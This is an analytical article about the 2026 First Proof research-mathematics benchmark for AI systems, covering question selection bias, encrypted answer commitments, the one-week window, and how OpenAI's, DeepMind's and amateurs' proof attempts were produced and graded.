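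The prompts contained the questions but not the authors' solutions, so the chats contained no human proofs for a model to memorize. A company that had the questions early could still gain time to give them to its own mathematicians, run its systems on them for longer, or train a model on similar problems. The trial of 4 and 5 February gave a head start of a day at most, because the questions became public on 5 February. The selection trials were a more serious exposure because they had been going on for weeks. To take advantage of this, however, a company would have had to break its own terms and pick out a handful of questions from an enormous number of chats before First Proof had launched.

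The chats also contained the AI systems' own answers. If one of these is correct, the company's servers hold a proof even though no mathematician typed it in. The correct answer the team got to question 9 is an example, and the file name suggests that it dates from 4 February. This would matter only if the company later trained a model on the chat, which the settings were supposed to prevent. Outsiders cannot check whether a company follows its settings, so this precaution depends on trusting the company.

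### The trial of 4 and 5 February

Just before the release, the team tested the ten questions on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, using two prompts. In both, they told the system that this was a research-level question with an answer, and asked for a complete, rigorous proof that met the standards of the mathematical literature. In one they added that the answer might not appear on the internet, and in the other they told the system to reason its way to the answer without searching the web.

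Telling a system that an answer exists probably makes it less likely to reply that the problem is open. The instruction not to search was only a request, since the team did not cut off web access. It also had no effect on what a model had retained from training. Comparing the two prompts can therefore suggest how much searching helped, but not how much of an answer came from reasoning rather than retained training material.

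Only questions 9 and 10 received correct answers. The team commented on the best attempts at each question, and sometimes on other runs:

| No. | What the AI systems produced |
|---|---|
| 1 | A citation of an old note by Hairer as if it were a full proof; another attempt started from a false statement |
| 2 | A good choice of function and a correct reduction to one key step, then an argument for that step based on a property that never holds |
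| 3 | A construction that used the very formula the question had ruled out, or an answer to a similar question that was already solved |
| 4 | A plan that could not work, with the ending left out |
| 5 | An essentially correct statement of the result, but a proof with some details only sketched or garbled |
| 6 | From Gemini, a claimed proof with a very vague ending; from ChatGPT, an admission that it could not answer, and a correct partial result |
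| 7 | Proofs that relied on a false lemma |
| 8 | The right first step, then an error in joining the pieces together |
| 9 | An essentially correct proof, different from Kileel's |
| 10 | A correct method, faster than Kolda's |

Many of the failures were hard to spot. The task in question 8 is to smooth a surface made of flat faces, which is always possible. The best attempts correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, using essentially Abouzaid's argument. They then had to make the corners and edges fit together. One attempt assumed that the regions around the corners and edges could be kept completely separate, although every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap but found it only after careful reading. He thinks a mathematician could repair these proofs with a lot of calculation.

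On question 6, Gemini correctly said that the constant Spielman asked about exists, but it did not prove this, and Spielman doubted that its approach could be turned into a correct proof. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't find the answer, which was less impressive but more useful to a mathematician. ChatGPT also proved that the constant, if it exists, can be at most 1/2. Spielman's proof shows that 1/42 works, so the best value lies between 1/42 and 1/2.

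The trial doesn't show much benefit from searching the web. The only serious attempt at question 4 came from the prompt that discouraged searching, as did the best answer to question 9. Some of the other attempts at question 9 included the claim that the relations Kileel asked for do not exist. On question 7, the same false lemma appeared under both prompts. With two systems and ten questions, the differences could easily be chance, and some answers changed from run to run.

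The two questions that the systems solved were probably among the less suitable ones by the team's own standard. In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026), Abouzaid said that the team had wanted problems that needed some originality and not just a mixture of standard techniques. Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both systems solved her question with a published technique that they did not cite, and Kileel's question closely resembles a theorem he published in 2024.

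### How the trials may have biased the set

Abouzaid and colleagues picked the questions by hand from their own work, kept only those with short proofs, and then used AI systems to help choose among them. They therefore claim too much when they describe the questions as a sample from the "true distribution" of what mathematicians are working on.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, can each solve 30% of research lemmas, though not always the same ones. The organisers start with 20 candidates, try them all on A, and throw out the six it solves. A may then score close to zero on the remaining 14, while B can still solve about four. B looks much better, although the two systems are equally good. Any test that removes the questions a particular system can solve has this problem, and it's worst for that system.

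First Proof's published criteria for February do not require that the AI systems fail, and the final set included two questions that the systems could solve. So the organisers do not seem to have kept only questions that the systems failed. But they say they tested more than ten questions to probe the boundary between what the models could and could not do. If this testing influenced which questions they kept, the share solved partly reflects the mix they chose.

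The other criteria have opposing effects on the test's difficulty. Removing questions with an existing answer makes the test harder than everyday research, where finding that somebody has already proved a lemma is often the best possible outcome. The limits on length make it easier, because they exclude questions that need long proofs or several pages of new definitions. The paper does not report how many candidates failed each criterion, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

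For these reasons, two correct answers out of ten do not mean that the systems of February 2026 could solve 20% of research lemmas. Even if the ten questions had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Difficulty became an explicit selection criterion in the second round. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to be confident that no standard approach would solve a problem and that no nearby proof in the literature would settle it. The trial models solved none of the ten problems the team chose. The team dropped two other candidates, one because an AI system immediately reduced it to a known result and one because a search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. In the graded test that followed, however, at least one of four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. One of the four systems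 was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the team had left out of the trials because it was not available without data retention.

A random sample would avoid much of this bias. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on randomly sampled conjectures by human mathematicians. But conjectures are unproved, so a model that fails on one may have missed a five-page argument or may have been trying to prove something false.

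## What did encrypting the answers and setting a one-week window achieve?

The authors posted their ten solutions in encrypted form rather than just keeping them on their own computers until 13 February. This lets outsiders check afterwards that the solutions existed from the start and that nobody has changed them since.

### From proof to locked file

A full version of the procedure has five steps:

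1. The authors write out their proofs.
2. They encrypt the file. A program scrambles it with a secret key, which is a string of random digits, and nobody can unscramble it without the key.
3. They publish the locked file with the questions, so that outsiders can save copies of it.
4. They wait while people try the questions.
5. They publish the plain solutions and the key. Anyone who saved the locked file can now open it and compare.

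Abouzaid and colleagues posted the encrypted file on the project's website, but their paper does not name the encryption method or explain how readers can get the key. They state that the published solutions are identical to the encrypted ones. Readers can confirm this only if they have the key and an old copy of the encrypted file.

Whoever runs a website can replace the files on it, and the paper calls the First Proof site a "private repository", presumably because the team ran it. The encrypted file is therefore good evidence only if somebody outside the team saved a copy before the solutions came out.

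An ordinary encrypted file has no timer, so releasing the answers on time depended on the authors. Howlett's statement before the deadline that the answers would "decrypt just before midnight" makes the release sound automatic.

### Hiding and binding

Cryptographers call a sealed record like this a commitment, and they want it to be both hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody can work out the contents before the author opens it, and binding means that the author cannot later open it to show something different from what went in.

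The encrypted record hid the answers from the people taking the test and bound the people who set it to the solutions they had already written. Without a binding record, an author who noticed a gap in a proof on 10 February, or saw a participant's neater argument online, could have quietly improved the solution before publishing it. The human side would then have looked better than it was.

This could matter for Kolda's question. She plans to use parts of the faster AI method from the team's trial, but the team published her own slower solution, so readers can see what she had without the AI's help. The encrypted file cannot prove that a human proof came before the AI answers from that trial, because the team ran the trial on 4 and 5 February and encrypted the solutions on 5 February. It can only prove that the proof came before whatever participants produced later.

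A cipher can hide an answer perfectly without committing anyone to it. Suppose Hairer writes yes as 1 and no as 0, tosses a coin to choose a secret key of 0 or 1, adds the key to his answer and announces whether the total is odd or even. The answer to his question is no, so if the key is 1, the total is 0 + 1 = 1 and he announces "odd". This doesn't reveal his answer, because a yes with the key 0 would also have given an odd total. But for the same reason, he could claim a week later that his key had been 0 and his answer yes.

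Doing this separately for every binary digit of a file gives a cipher called the one-time pad. Nobody can break it if the key is random, secret and used only once. But its user can calculate a key that decrypts the published file into any other file of the same length.

Most modern ciphers use a short key, often 256 binary digits, which makes cheating much harder. A five-page proof takes up about 100,000 binary digits. There are 2^256 possible keys, so an encrypted file can decrypt to at most 2^256 different texts, out of about 2^100,000 texts of that length. The chance that a wrong key produces another readable proof is practically zero, so someone who encrypts a file honestly cannot later produce a key that turns it into a different proof.

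Someone who plans to cheat from the beginning has more options. Cryptographers have built files that decrypt to one valid document with one key and a different valid document with another. Each key turns the part meant for the other key into gibberish, and the file is laid out so that the program displaying it skips the gibberish.

Many ciphers also attach a short tag, which the software checks before it opens the file, but this doesn't necessarily prevent the trick. In AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, the tag is a sum in which each block of the locked file is multiplied by a power of a number derived from the key. A cheat who knows both keys can choose one block by solving a linear equation, so that the same tag is correct for both keys. The designers of such ciphers were worried about outsiders who don't know the key, not the person who chose it.

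This is a small worry for First Proof, because the mathematicians behind it would have needed two complete sets of solutions on 5 February, and it is hard to see what they would have gained from the second. A forecaster has a much better reason to prepare two sealed predictions if the aim is to be right whatever happens.

A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, is a simpler way to bind an author to what the file says. The author can publish the hash first and the file later, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that they match. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a very different hash. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The best general method of finding such a pair would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's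 computers could make.

A hash can fail to hide its contents if they are easy to guess. If Hairer had published the hash of the word "no", anyone could have hashed "yes" and "no" and seen which matched. A proof of several pages is much harder to guess, and adding a long random string to the file before hashing it removes the problem.

An encrypted file contains the full text, so a leaked key or weak password would have exposed all ten solutions early to everyone who had a copy. Nobody can recover the solutions from a hash, but the authors would have had to keep the original safe and publish it themselves. They could have used both methods by posting a hash of the unencrypted solutions next to the encrypted file. That would have settled any doubt about the cipher and let readers check the published solutions without a key.

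The Ramanujan Machine, a project that uses computers to search for new mathematical formulas, used hashes in its own 2026 challenge. Its website lists each submission by its SHA-256 hash and arrival time, to the second. The time matters because the organisers promise to credit people who prove open conjectures in order of submission.

No commitment can be perfect in both respects. If a sealed record fits only one possible message, someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every message and key. If it fits several messages, an author with the same power could find a second way to open it. In practice, commitments rely on at least one of these searches taking far too long for any real computer.

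### Sealed claims before computers

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on the evening of First Proof's release that it "revives an archaic practice (from the era of Gauss)" of publishing a proof in sealed form first (Tao, 2026). The best-known examples are well over a century older than the work of Carl Friedrich Gauss (1777–1855). Scientists in the 1600s used anagrams to claim a discovery while they went on checking it.

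In 1610 Galileo looked at Saturn and sent other astronomers, including Johannes Kepler, a string of 37 jumbled letters. Months later he revealed that they spelled *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". Kepler had meanwhile rearranged them into a rough Latin greeting to the twin companions of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two moons there. Kepler's version uses the same 37 letters, if *u* and *v* count as one letter, as they did in Latin. The anagram hid Galileo's claim fairly well, but someone dishonest could have used it to claim either discovery.

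Galileo's claim that Saturn was three bodies was also wrong. He had seen its ring on either side of the planet. Christiaan Huygens worked this out and published his explanation as an anagram in 1656, then in plain Latin three years later. The two anagrams are equally good records of who claimed what and when, although only one of the claims was true.

Robert Hooke did the same in 1676 with his law of springs. He printed 14 letters in alphabetical order, *ceiiinosssttuv*, and explained in 1678 that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". Those letters can be arranged in about a billion ways. That was enough to protect Hooke from his rivals, but a modern computer with a Latin dictionary would search them quickly.

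A better method existed in Gauss's time, and it is closer to what First Proof did. The Academy of Sciences in Paris accepted sealed envelopes and kept them until somebody asked to have them opened. An author could submit a complete argument but not change it later, because the Academy had the envelope. In 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a young mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a manuscript on random processes, and he died a few months later. When the Academy opened the envelope in 2000, it contained important results that others had since discovered independently and published.

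The same limits apply to a file sealed with modern encryption. It can show that its authors had a particular text by a particular date, but not that the proof is correct, so specialists still have to read it once it is open. It also can't rule out that someone else has a proof, either unpublished or in an old paper under another name. People who made anagrams mostly wanted credit for being first, whereas First Proof was mainly meant to keep its answers away from AI systems for a few days. A sealed file cannot do that if something close to the answer is already on the web.

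### Why the window was short

The window ran from a Thursday to the end of Friday the following week, so participants had between eight and nine days, including one weekend.

Abouzaid and colleagues promised to release the answers "about a week" after the questions, without explaining why they chose that length. The most obvious advantage of a short window is that people have little time to solve the questions themselves. Commenters on the forum Hacker News argued about this on the day of the release. One wanted at least a month. Another replied that an AI system can write out a proof much faster than a human, so a short deadline makes it harder to pass off human work as AI work.

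That argument is reasonable, but a one-week limit does not rule out human solutions. OpenAI estimated that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the questions in a week, though it noted that at least a couple had been open for years. Tao expected that experts in the relevant fields could solve a fair fraction with AI tools, but he thought non-experts would struggle even to check an AI system's answers. The number of fields probably gave more protection than the deadline, because anyone trying to fake a full set of answers would have needed several kinds of specialist at short notice.

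The short window also limited how much could leak before the answers came out. The organisers had invited people to share their results online during that time, and each day gave participants another chance to post a draft that somebody else's AI system could find. Because the window was short, the authors' collaborators also did not have to hold back their own papers for long.

An even shorter window would have disadvantaged the many participants who were amateurs or had other jobs, as well as slower AI systems. Feng and colleagues report that their Google DeepMind agent, Aletheia, used about ten times as much computation on question 7 as it had on any earlier problem. A deadline of a few hours, like those that keep olympiad results uncontaminated, would have favoured whoever had the most computers.

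An AI system can also change within a week. OpenAI used a model that was still being trained during the window. James Lee, a researcher there, recalled that it solved questions 9 and 10 over the first weekend, then question 6, and question 4 two days after that.

The window was needed because the questions were public. Publishing them let any mathematician judge whether they were realistic and clearly worded, and let anyone test a system that the organisers had never heard of. If the questions had been private, the organisers would have had no reason to hurry, but everyone else would have had to trust their account of what the questions were and how the systems had done. The drawback of publishing was that each question could be used only once.

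The organisers wanted to allow web search for realism, and because the questions were public, they could not have enforced a ban anyway. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that the best AI systems are now so good at searching the literature that it is hard to tell searching from problem-solving. The organisers encrypted the answers to separate the two without taking away a normal research tool. A system could look up any published theorem, but it would still have to produce the missing argument itself, unless someone had already posted it online.

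In the next round, the organisers ran the tests themselves, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. They did not use an open window.

### How participants proved their timing

After the solutions were released, anyone could copy them. The organisers therefore regarded AI solutions finished before the release as the most credible, but their paper gave no procedure for proving when a solution was finished, so participants had to find their own. In the paper, the organisers asked only that people share their results and, ideally, a complete transcript of their work with the AI system.

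Google DeepMind e-mailed its solutions to the organisers at 11:07 pm on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline. Feng and colleagues explain that they didn't have internal permission to publish before the official solutions came out, so they sent the e-mail to certify that they had not used those solutions. They posted their work publicly on the morning of 18 February, and Abouzaid confirmed in the same online thread that it had existed before the deadline.

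This is good evidence, because it comes from someone outside the company who already knew the answers and had nothing to gain from DeepMind's success. The e-mail also included DeepMind's early estimate of which solutions were correct, so the company could not later quietly drop the wrong ones and claim it had never believed in them. But only the e-mail's recipients can compare the two versions. A public hash would have let everyone compare them without revealing any of the mathematics, although DeepMind might have needed permission for that as well.

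The e-mail also contained a mistake. DeepMind had run two versions of Aletheia, and the file labelled as the first version's answer to question 10 was really the second version's. Feng and colleagues added the first version's answer later, so the e-mail doesn't prove when that answer was finished. The mistake doesn't affect whether DeepMind solved question 10, because the experts it consulted judged both versions' answers correct.

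OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten questions at midnight, one minute after the deadline. In a minute somebody could change a "yes" to a "no", but could hardly read ten specialist proofs and write a different version of each. The posting time is therefore strong evidence against copying from the official solutions. OpenAI's account gives only this time and does not mention a hash published beforehand. If the company did publish one earlier that evening, anyone with the original file can use it to rule out even last-minute changes. The later version would not match the hash, because OpenAI added an appendix about its prompts and any change to a file changes its hash.

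Amateurs had simpler ways to date their work. In their *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition* (Althofer and Wolz, 2026), two German retirees posted dated notes on their attempts from 10 February onwards. They had several AI systems pass work back and forth, and found most of the answers unsatisfying. Some entries give the time to the minute, such as a long description of their method at 11:55 pm on 12 February. A website's owner can change its dates, so a diary like this is weaker evidence than an e-mail to somebody else, unless an outsider saved a copy at the time. However, the two men claimed so little that nobody had much reason to doubt them.

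Mathematicians have also begun to use hashes to protect themselves from AI systems. In the forum thread *some sha 256 hashes* (2026), someone published the hash of a draft paper in August before asking an online AI system to comment on it. If the result were later presented as an AI discovery, the author could show that the draft came first. Another user objected that a hash cannot track where the text goes, because it no longer matches once a system has summarised the paper or passed on only part of it. The objection is correct, but the author can still use the hash to prove the draft's date.

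None of these methods shows whether a proof is right. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at question 2 was probably correct, but withdrew the claim after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. A day or so before the release, Tao predicted many claims, "both trustworthy and dubious". He recommended translating AI proofs into Lean so that a computer can check them. But an AI system that does the translation without an expert's supervision may add an assumption that makes the proof trivial, or misstate the question slightly and prove the wrong thing.

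## How did AI systems do, and what did the design leave uncontrolled?

By late February 2026, in-house systems at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had together produced likely proofs for eight of the ten questions. Amateurs and academics using publicly available models had solved about three. Later systems have surpassed these results. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that by August, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade.

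The encryption kept participants from copying the official solutions, but it could not stop a mathematician from guiding an AI system, or limit how many attempts and how much computing power anyone used. It also could not show whether a new proof was correct.

### OpenAI's attempts

When OpenAI posted its ten attempts on 14 February, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on social media that he and his colleagues thought six were probably correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Six days later OpenAI put the number at five (questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), with several others still under review. Sun (2026) reports in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* that mathematicians discussing the proofs online agreed that those for questions 4 and 6 were correct.

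OpenAI's staff helped the model in several ways. They sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After experts read some of the proofs, the staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some questions, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. The company called this "a fast sprint" and conceded that it was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

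Unlike help with formatting, a hint about strategy can add a lot of mathematics, because much of the work of finding a proof is knowing which approach is worth another try. The organisers had asked participants for complete transcripts, which would show how strong the hints were, but OpenAI's researchers did not keep clear records, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. The researchers later published examples of prompts meant to simulate what they had typed. They also proposed a prompting method to replace the human steps, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

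### DeepMind's attempts

DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, has one component that writes a candidate proof and another that checks it and can send it back. Feng and colleagues pasted in each question exactly as the organisers had written it. They then gave Aletheia's answers to Gemini 3 Deep Think, with a fixed prompt telling it to act as a journal reviewer, label each proof correct, wrong or fixable, and write out a final version. This step removed an answer to question 3 and revised two others. Nobody intervened while the system was producing its answers, and the people who read them afterwards did not ask it to explain proofs they found unclear.

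The team ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, built on different Gemini models. It then asked at least two academic mathematicians to judge the answers to each question, some of them partly affiliated with Google. The table shows their verdicts next to OpenAI's own estimates:

| No. | OpenAI's estimate, 20 February | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
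| 2 | Withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | Likely correct | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Likely correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | Likely correct | No answer | No answer |
| 7 | Not claimed | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Not claimed | Inadequate | Correct, by five experts to two |
| 9 | Likely correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Likely correct | Correct | Correct |

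DeepMind counted a question as solved if either version of Aletheia had solved it, for a total of six. On the other four, both versions either reported that they had found no solution or ran out of time. Scientific American wrongly reported that Google had posted answers to all ten. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to hold back doubtful answers because mathematicians have little time for checking, and many would rather get fewer answers they can rely on. Reviewers accepted nine of the twelve answers the two versions gave. OpenAI vouched for five of its ten.

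OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems both solved questions 5, 9 and 10, but only OpenAI's solved 4 and 6, and only DeepMind's solved 2, 7 and 8. Neither company claimed a solution to question 1 or 3. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Williams said the systems' different strengths surprised her.

### Everyone else's attempts

Many of the public efforts used several language models that checked one another's work. Scientific American reports that together these efforts solved only one problem beyond the two that publicly available models had solved in the organisers' own trial.

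*A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes one of the more elaborate efforts. Corneli supervised AI agents for about 55 hours. Several copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote proofs, and OpenAI's Codex criticised them. The agents drafted answers to all ten questions in under two hours, and the early drafts treated every question as solved. After many rounds of criticism, Corneli still counted six questions as closed, though two of these had checks outstanding. He counted the other four as partial or conditional.

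At least one of the six proofs appears to be wrong. The outline of the proof for question 1 starts by relating Hairer's random field to a simpler one, the free field, and concludes that the original and shifted fields have the same events of probability zero. Hairer proved the opposite. He had seen the same false start in the organisers' trial, where an AI system assumed that his field and the free field have the same events of probability zero. The agents' criticism of one another did not remove this basic error.

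The gap between eight problems and three is hard for outsiders to explain. Scientific American suggests that the companies may have had better models, better software around them or undisclosed help from mathematicians. The February round could not distinguish between these explanations because the organisers did not run the companies' systems themselves.

### What counted as an autonomous solution

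The organisers wrote on their website that an AI model has answered a question if it can produce a proof "in an autonomous way" that meets the usual standards of rigour and scholarship in mathematics. The model should not rely on a person for any mathematical idea or content, or for help in isolating the core of the problem. Its citations should give precise statement numbers and refer to peer-reviewed articles or public preprints.

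OpenAI's hints about strategy seem to conflict with this definition. The editor who introduced Kolda's essay on the challenge called the company's human input "strictly against the rules of the project". But Feng and colleagues describe the round as an experimental trial "without clearly defined rules".

Feng and colleagues found the definition of autonomy ambiguous even when they tried to follow it. A reviewer might ask an AI system to clarify a technical point, and the system might respond with a more rigorous argument, as often happens between referees and authors. Feng and colleagues thought the result could still count as autonomous, provided the full transcript was available and observers agreed that the reviewer had supplied no mathematical content. They added that it takes an expert to know which points to ask about.

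A request for clarification can reveal an error without supplying any new mathematics. If Abouzaid had asked the AI system in the organisers' trial of Question 8 why the regions around the surface's corners and edges don't overlap, he would have told it exactly where the proof was broken. OpenAI's requests for clarification could have had the same effect, although the company says their purpose was to make the reasoning easier to verify.

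An autonomous system can also have a great deal of human knowledge built into it. For example, DeepMind's engineers wrote the instructions that make Aletheia check its work. The organisers' definition allows this if it rules out only human help with the particular question, which seems to be how DeepMind read it. If it also ruled out human help in designing the system, no AI system would qualify, since people design them all.

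### Choosing among several attempts

The second ambiguity on DeepMind's list was whether an expert may pick the best of several attempts. Feng and colleagues thought that the rules did not forbid this, but that it offered "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI system's ability.

A system with a 20% chance of proving a lemma on each attempt would solve two of ten lemmas on average if it tried each one once. If it tried each one five times, and an expert picked out a correct proof whenever there was one, it would solve nearly seven on average, because the chance of all five attempts failing is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The system would be no better at proving lemmas, but the expert would have supplied the ability to recognise a correct proof, which is a large part of what a mathematician would want from the system.

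This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice a system often repeats its mistakes, so the real advantage is usually smaller. The organisers saw this when two attempts at question 7 relied on the same false lemma. For Aletheia the advantage was one or two problems, since version A solved four alone and version B solved five, counting question 8, while the pair solved six. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on their own expertise when they chose a preferred answer to each question.

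The headline scores therefore measure different things, and ranking the systems by them would favour whichever team put in the most effort. The organisers' two out of ten came from systems that answered each prompt once. DeepMind's six is the best of two attempts, and OpenAI's five includes some questions for which people chose among "a few" attempts.

Epoch AI, a research group, lists similar problems with announcements of AI results in mathematics generally. One is that companies announce successes and not failures, so the solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". First Proof improved on this by fixing the ten questions in advance. Because OpenAI and DeepMind each reported on all ten, readers can see which ones they failed to solve. But others who tried the questions and failed did not have to report it, and readers cannot tell from a fixed list how many attempts were made at each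 question. The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's ten solutions from August. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but as Willison points out, it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

### Unequal computing power

First Proof set no limit on computing power and did not ask participants to report how much they used. Feng and colleagues give only relative figures, which show that each of Aletheia's answers took more computation than its developers had earlier used to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's account gives no figure.

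Some individuals also used a lot of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Corneli's logs record about 1.8 billion over roughly two days. About 95% of these were stored text that the models were rereading. Codex wrote about four million tokens, the length of several dozen books.

The second round gives a rough idea of how much extra computation helps. ProofCouncil is a harness, meaning software that calls a model many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the harness cost about $350 per problem and solved six of the nine problems in the comparison. A single query per problem to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four. The harness solved two more problems at nearly 30 times the cost, but with only nine problems, that difference could be partly luck.

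Human effort can also replace computation. Two of DeepMind's collaborators, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, solved question 10 with the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think by sampling several outputs and combining the best parts. Their method was as efficient as the one Aletheia A found by itself, and finding it took much less computing. But Feng and colleagues do not call the result strictly autonomous. A participant who reported only the finished proof would have made the public model look as capable as Aletheia A.

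### Why the proofs were hard to grade

The organisers had no formal grading scheme and did not grade the submissions. Mathematicians discussed the proofs on a public message board instead. This let specialists respond quickly and correct one another, but nobody had to review every submission. A proof with no comments could be correct or just unread. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to check.

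Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the project, told Scientific American that the models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" alongside their correct proofs. According to the same article, the models may cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Human errors are usually easier to anticipate. A referee can often assume that someone who uses a specialist term correctly also understands it, but Abouzaid said the AI systems made mistakes that no human who knew the words would make.

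Aletheia A's answer to question 7 relied on the Euler characteristic, which for a shape built from finitely many pieces is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, and so on in higher dimensions. If a symmetry swaps all the pieces in pairs, each of these numbers is even, so the Euler characteristic is even too. The space in question 7 has an odd Euler characteristic, so it apparently cannot have such a symmetry, and the answer must be no.

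Gemini correctly answered no, but its argument is wrong. The space is infinite, so its Euler characteristic can't be found by counting pieces and has to be defined another way. With that definition, the rule about pairs can fail. Weinberger's official comments describe an infinite space that has a symmetry of this kind and an Euler characteristic of 1. Gemini missed the problem, as someone who knew only the familiar rule easily could. The answer had been judged fixable and revised at the review step, but the revision still contained the error.

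Sun tested whether newer AI systems could do the checking. He collected 21 proofs from First Proof, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 flawed. Three checkers based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted Aletheia A's answer to question 7 every time he ran them. The simplest checker, which read the whole proof at once, misjudged about two flawed proofs and three valid ones on average. Sun's own method made the system write out each step in detail and justify every outside theorem. It caught all ten flawed proofs but also rejected three valid ones. It rejected one of these over a property that specialists in the field take for granted.

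Experts could disagree about an answer's grade even when they agreed about the mathematics. Before the deadline, three outside specialists judged Aletheia B's answer to question 8 correct, but a mathematician at Google had reservations. DeepMind then sought more opinions, for a total of seven. Five experts accepted the proof and two considered it incomplete, but none said it contained an error. The doubts concerned the step that extends the smoothing from the corners to the edges, the same step at which the proofs in the organisers' trial had failed.

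DeepMind had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions, and the experts differed on how much revision is minor. Most of them, including some who accepted the proof, thought parts of it were vague. A stricter standard would therefore have lowered DeepMind's score to five without anyone finding a mistake. Feng and colleagues also say that many of their answers did not meet the organisers' citation rule, so applying that rule literally would have lowered the score further.

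### How OpenAI's answer to question 2 fell

Question 2 was whether a single function can make a certain integral nonzero for every member of a large family. OpenAI's staff had consulted experts about their proofs but withdrew their claim to have solved this question only after the official comments came out. Sun later used OpenAI's proof as one of his examples of a flawed proof.

OpenAI did not identify the faulty step in its statement. But Nelson explained why the question is easy to get wrong when he commented on a different attempt, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in the organisers' trial. ChatGPT chose a suitable function and correctly reduced the problem to showing that one integral is not zero. It then tried to make the quantity inside the integral constant wherever it is nonzero. If that were possible, nothing could cancel and the result would be obvious.

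It is not possible even in the simplest case, where the integral is a version of a Gauss sum. This is a sum of complex numbers that point in different directions and partly cancel. One small example is

*e*^(2π*i*/5) − *e*^(4π*i*/5) − *e*^(6π*i*/5) + *e*^(8π*i*/5) = √5.

The four terms are all different, but they do not cancel completely, and a correct proof has to show this. ChatGPT tried to avoid cancellation altogether, citing what it called a "standard" existence result, with a condition that Nelson says never holds. A reader from another field would probably have accepted the citation, because the argument before it was sound.

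DeepMind's experts accepted both of Aletheia's answers to the same question, so an AI system could solve the problem at the time. But a reader without the relevant expertise had little chance of telling these proofs from OpenAI's.

### Disappointment and surprise

The first reactions were mixed. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had recently used AI to solve one of Erdős's problems, told Scientific American that the models "seem to have struggled" and that he was somewhat disappointed. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at Sorbonne University, said colleagues had told him they were in shock. A few months earlier, AI systems probably could not have produced even a few valid proofs of research lemmas.

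These comments appeared in an article that covers OpenAI's attempts but not DeepMind's, which became public on 18 February. Litt said in the same article that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models, and this proved about right. Once both companies' results were known, he said the overall performance was higher than he had expected. Williams was also impressed, though she described the questions as at the edge of what AI models could solve "perhaps together with experts".

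Mathematicians choosing a tool in February 2026 had reason to be disappointed, because the best public models usually failed and their wrong answers could take a specialist hours to refute. DeepMind's results are the best evidence that people were also right to be surprised by what AI could do. The company published its prompts and the raw outputs, nobody intervened while the system was working, and reviewers agreed unanimously on five of the six solutions. Abouzaid's reservation was that the correct AI proofs he had seen had the flavour of nineteenth-century mathematics, when "we're trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century".

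The organisers replied that the round was an experiment. "Our goal was to get feedback," Abouzaid said. In their original paper, he and his colleagues had hoped to learn how best to prompt the systems, what form an answer should take, how to grade it and whether they had missed any contamination. AI companies put more work into the questions than the organisers had expected, which made the lack of rules a bigger problem than it would have been among a few curious mathematicians. For the next round, the organisers decided to run the AI systems themselves and pay anonymous referees to check the proofs.

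## Did earlier material reach the AI systems anyway?

Earlier material did reach the AI systems, but it rarely included an answer. In their comments on their own trial, Abouzaid and colleagues describe closely related work that was already available for five of the ten questions (1, 3, 5, 9 and 10). That material included the answer only for question 1, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind claimed a proof for that question. Useful published work already existed for both questions that the systems solved in the trial, 9 and 10.

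### From a copied answer to a borrowed tool

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that reports of AI successes in mathematics often leave out "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Contamination is a matter of degree because related work can be anything from a complete solution to a standard tool. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take up Tao's phrase and describe a range of cases. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results, which can be legitimate research.

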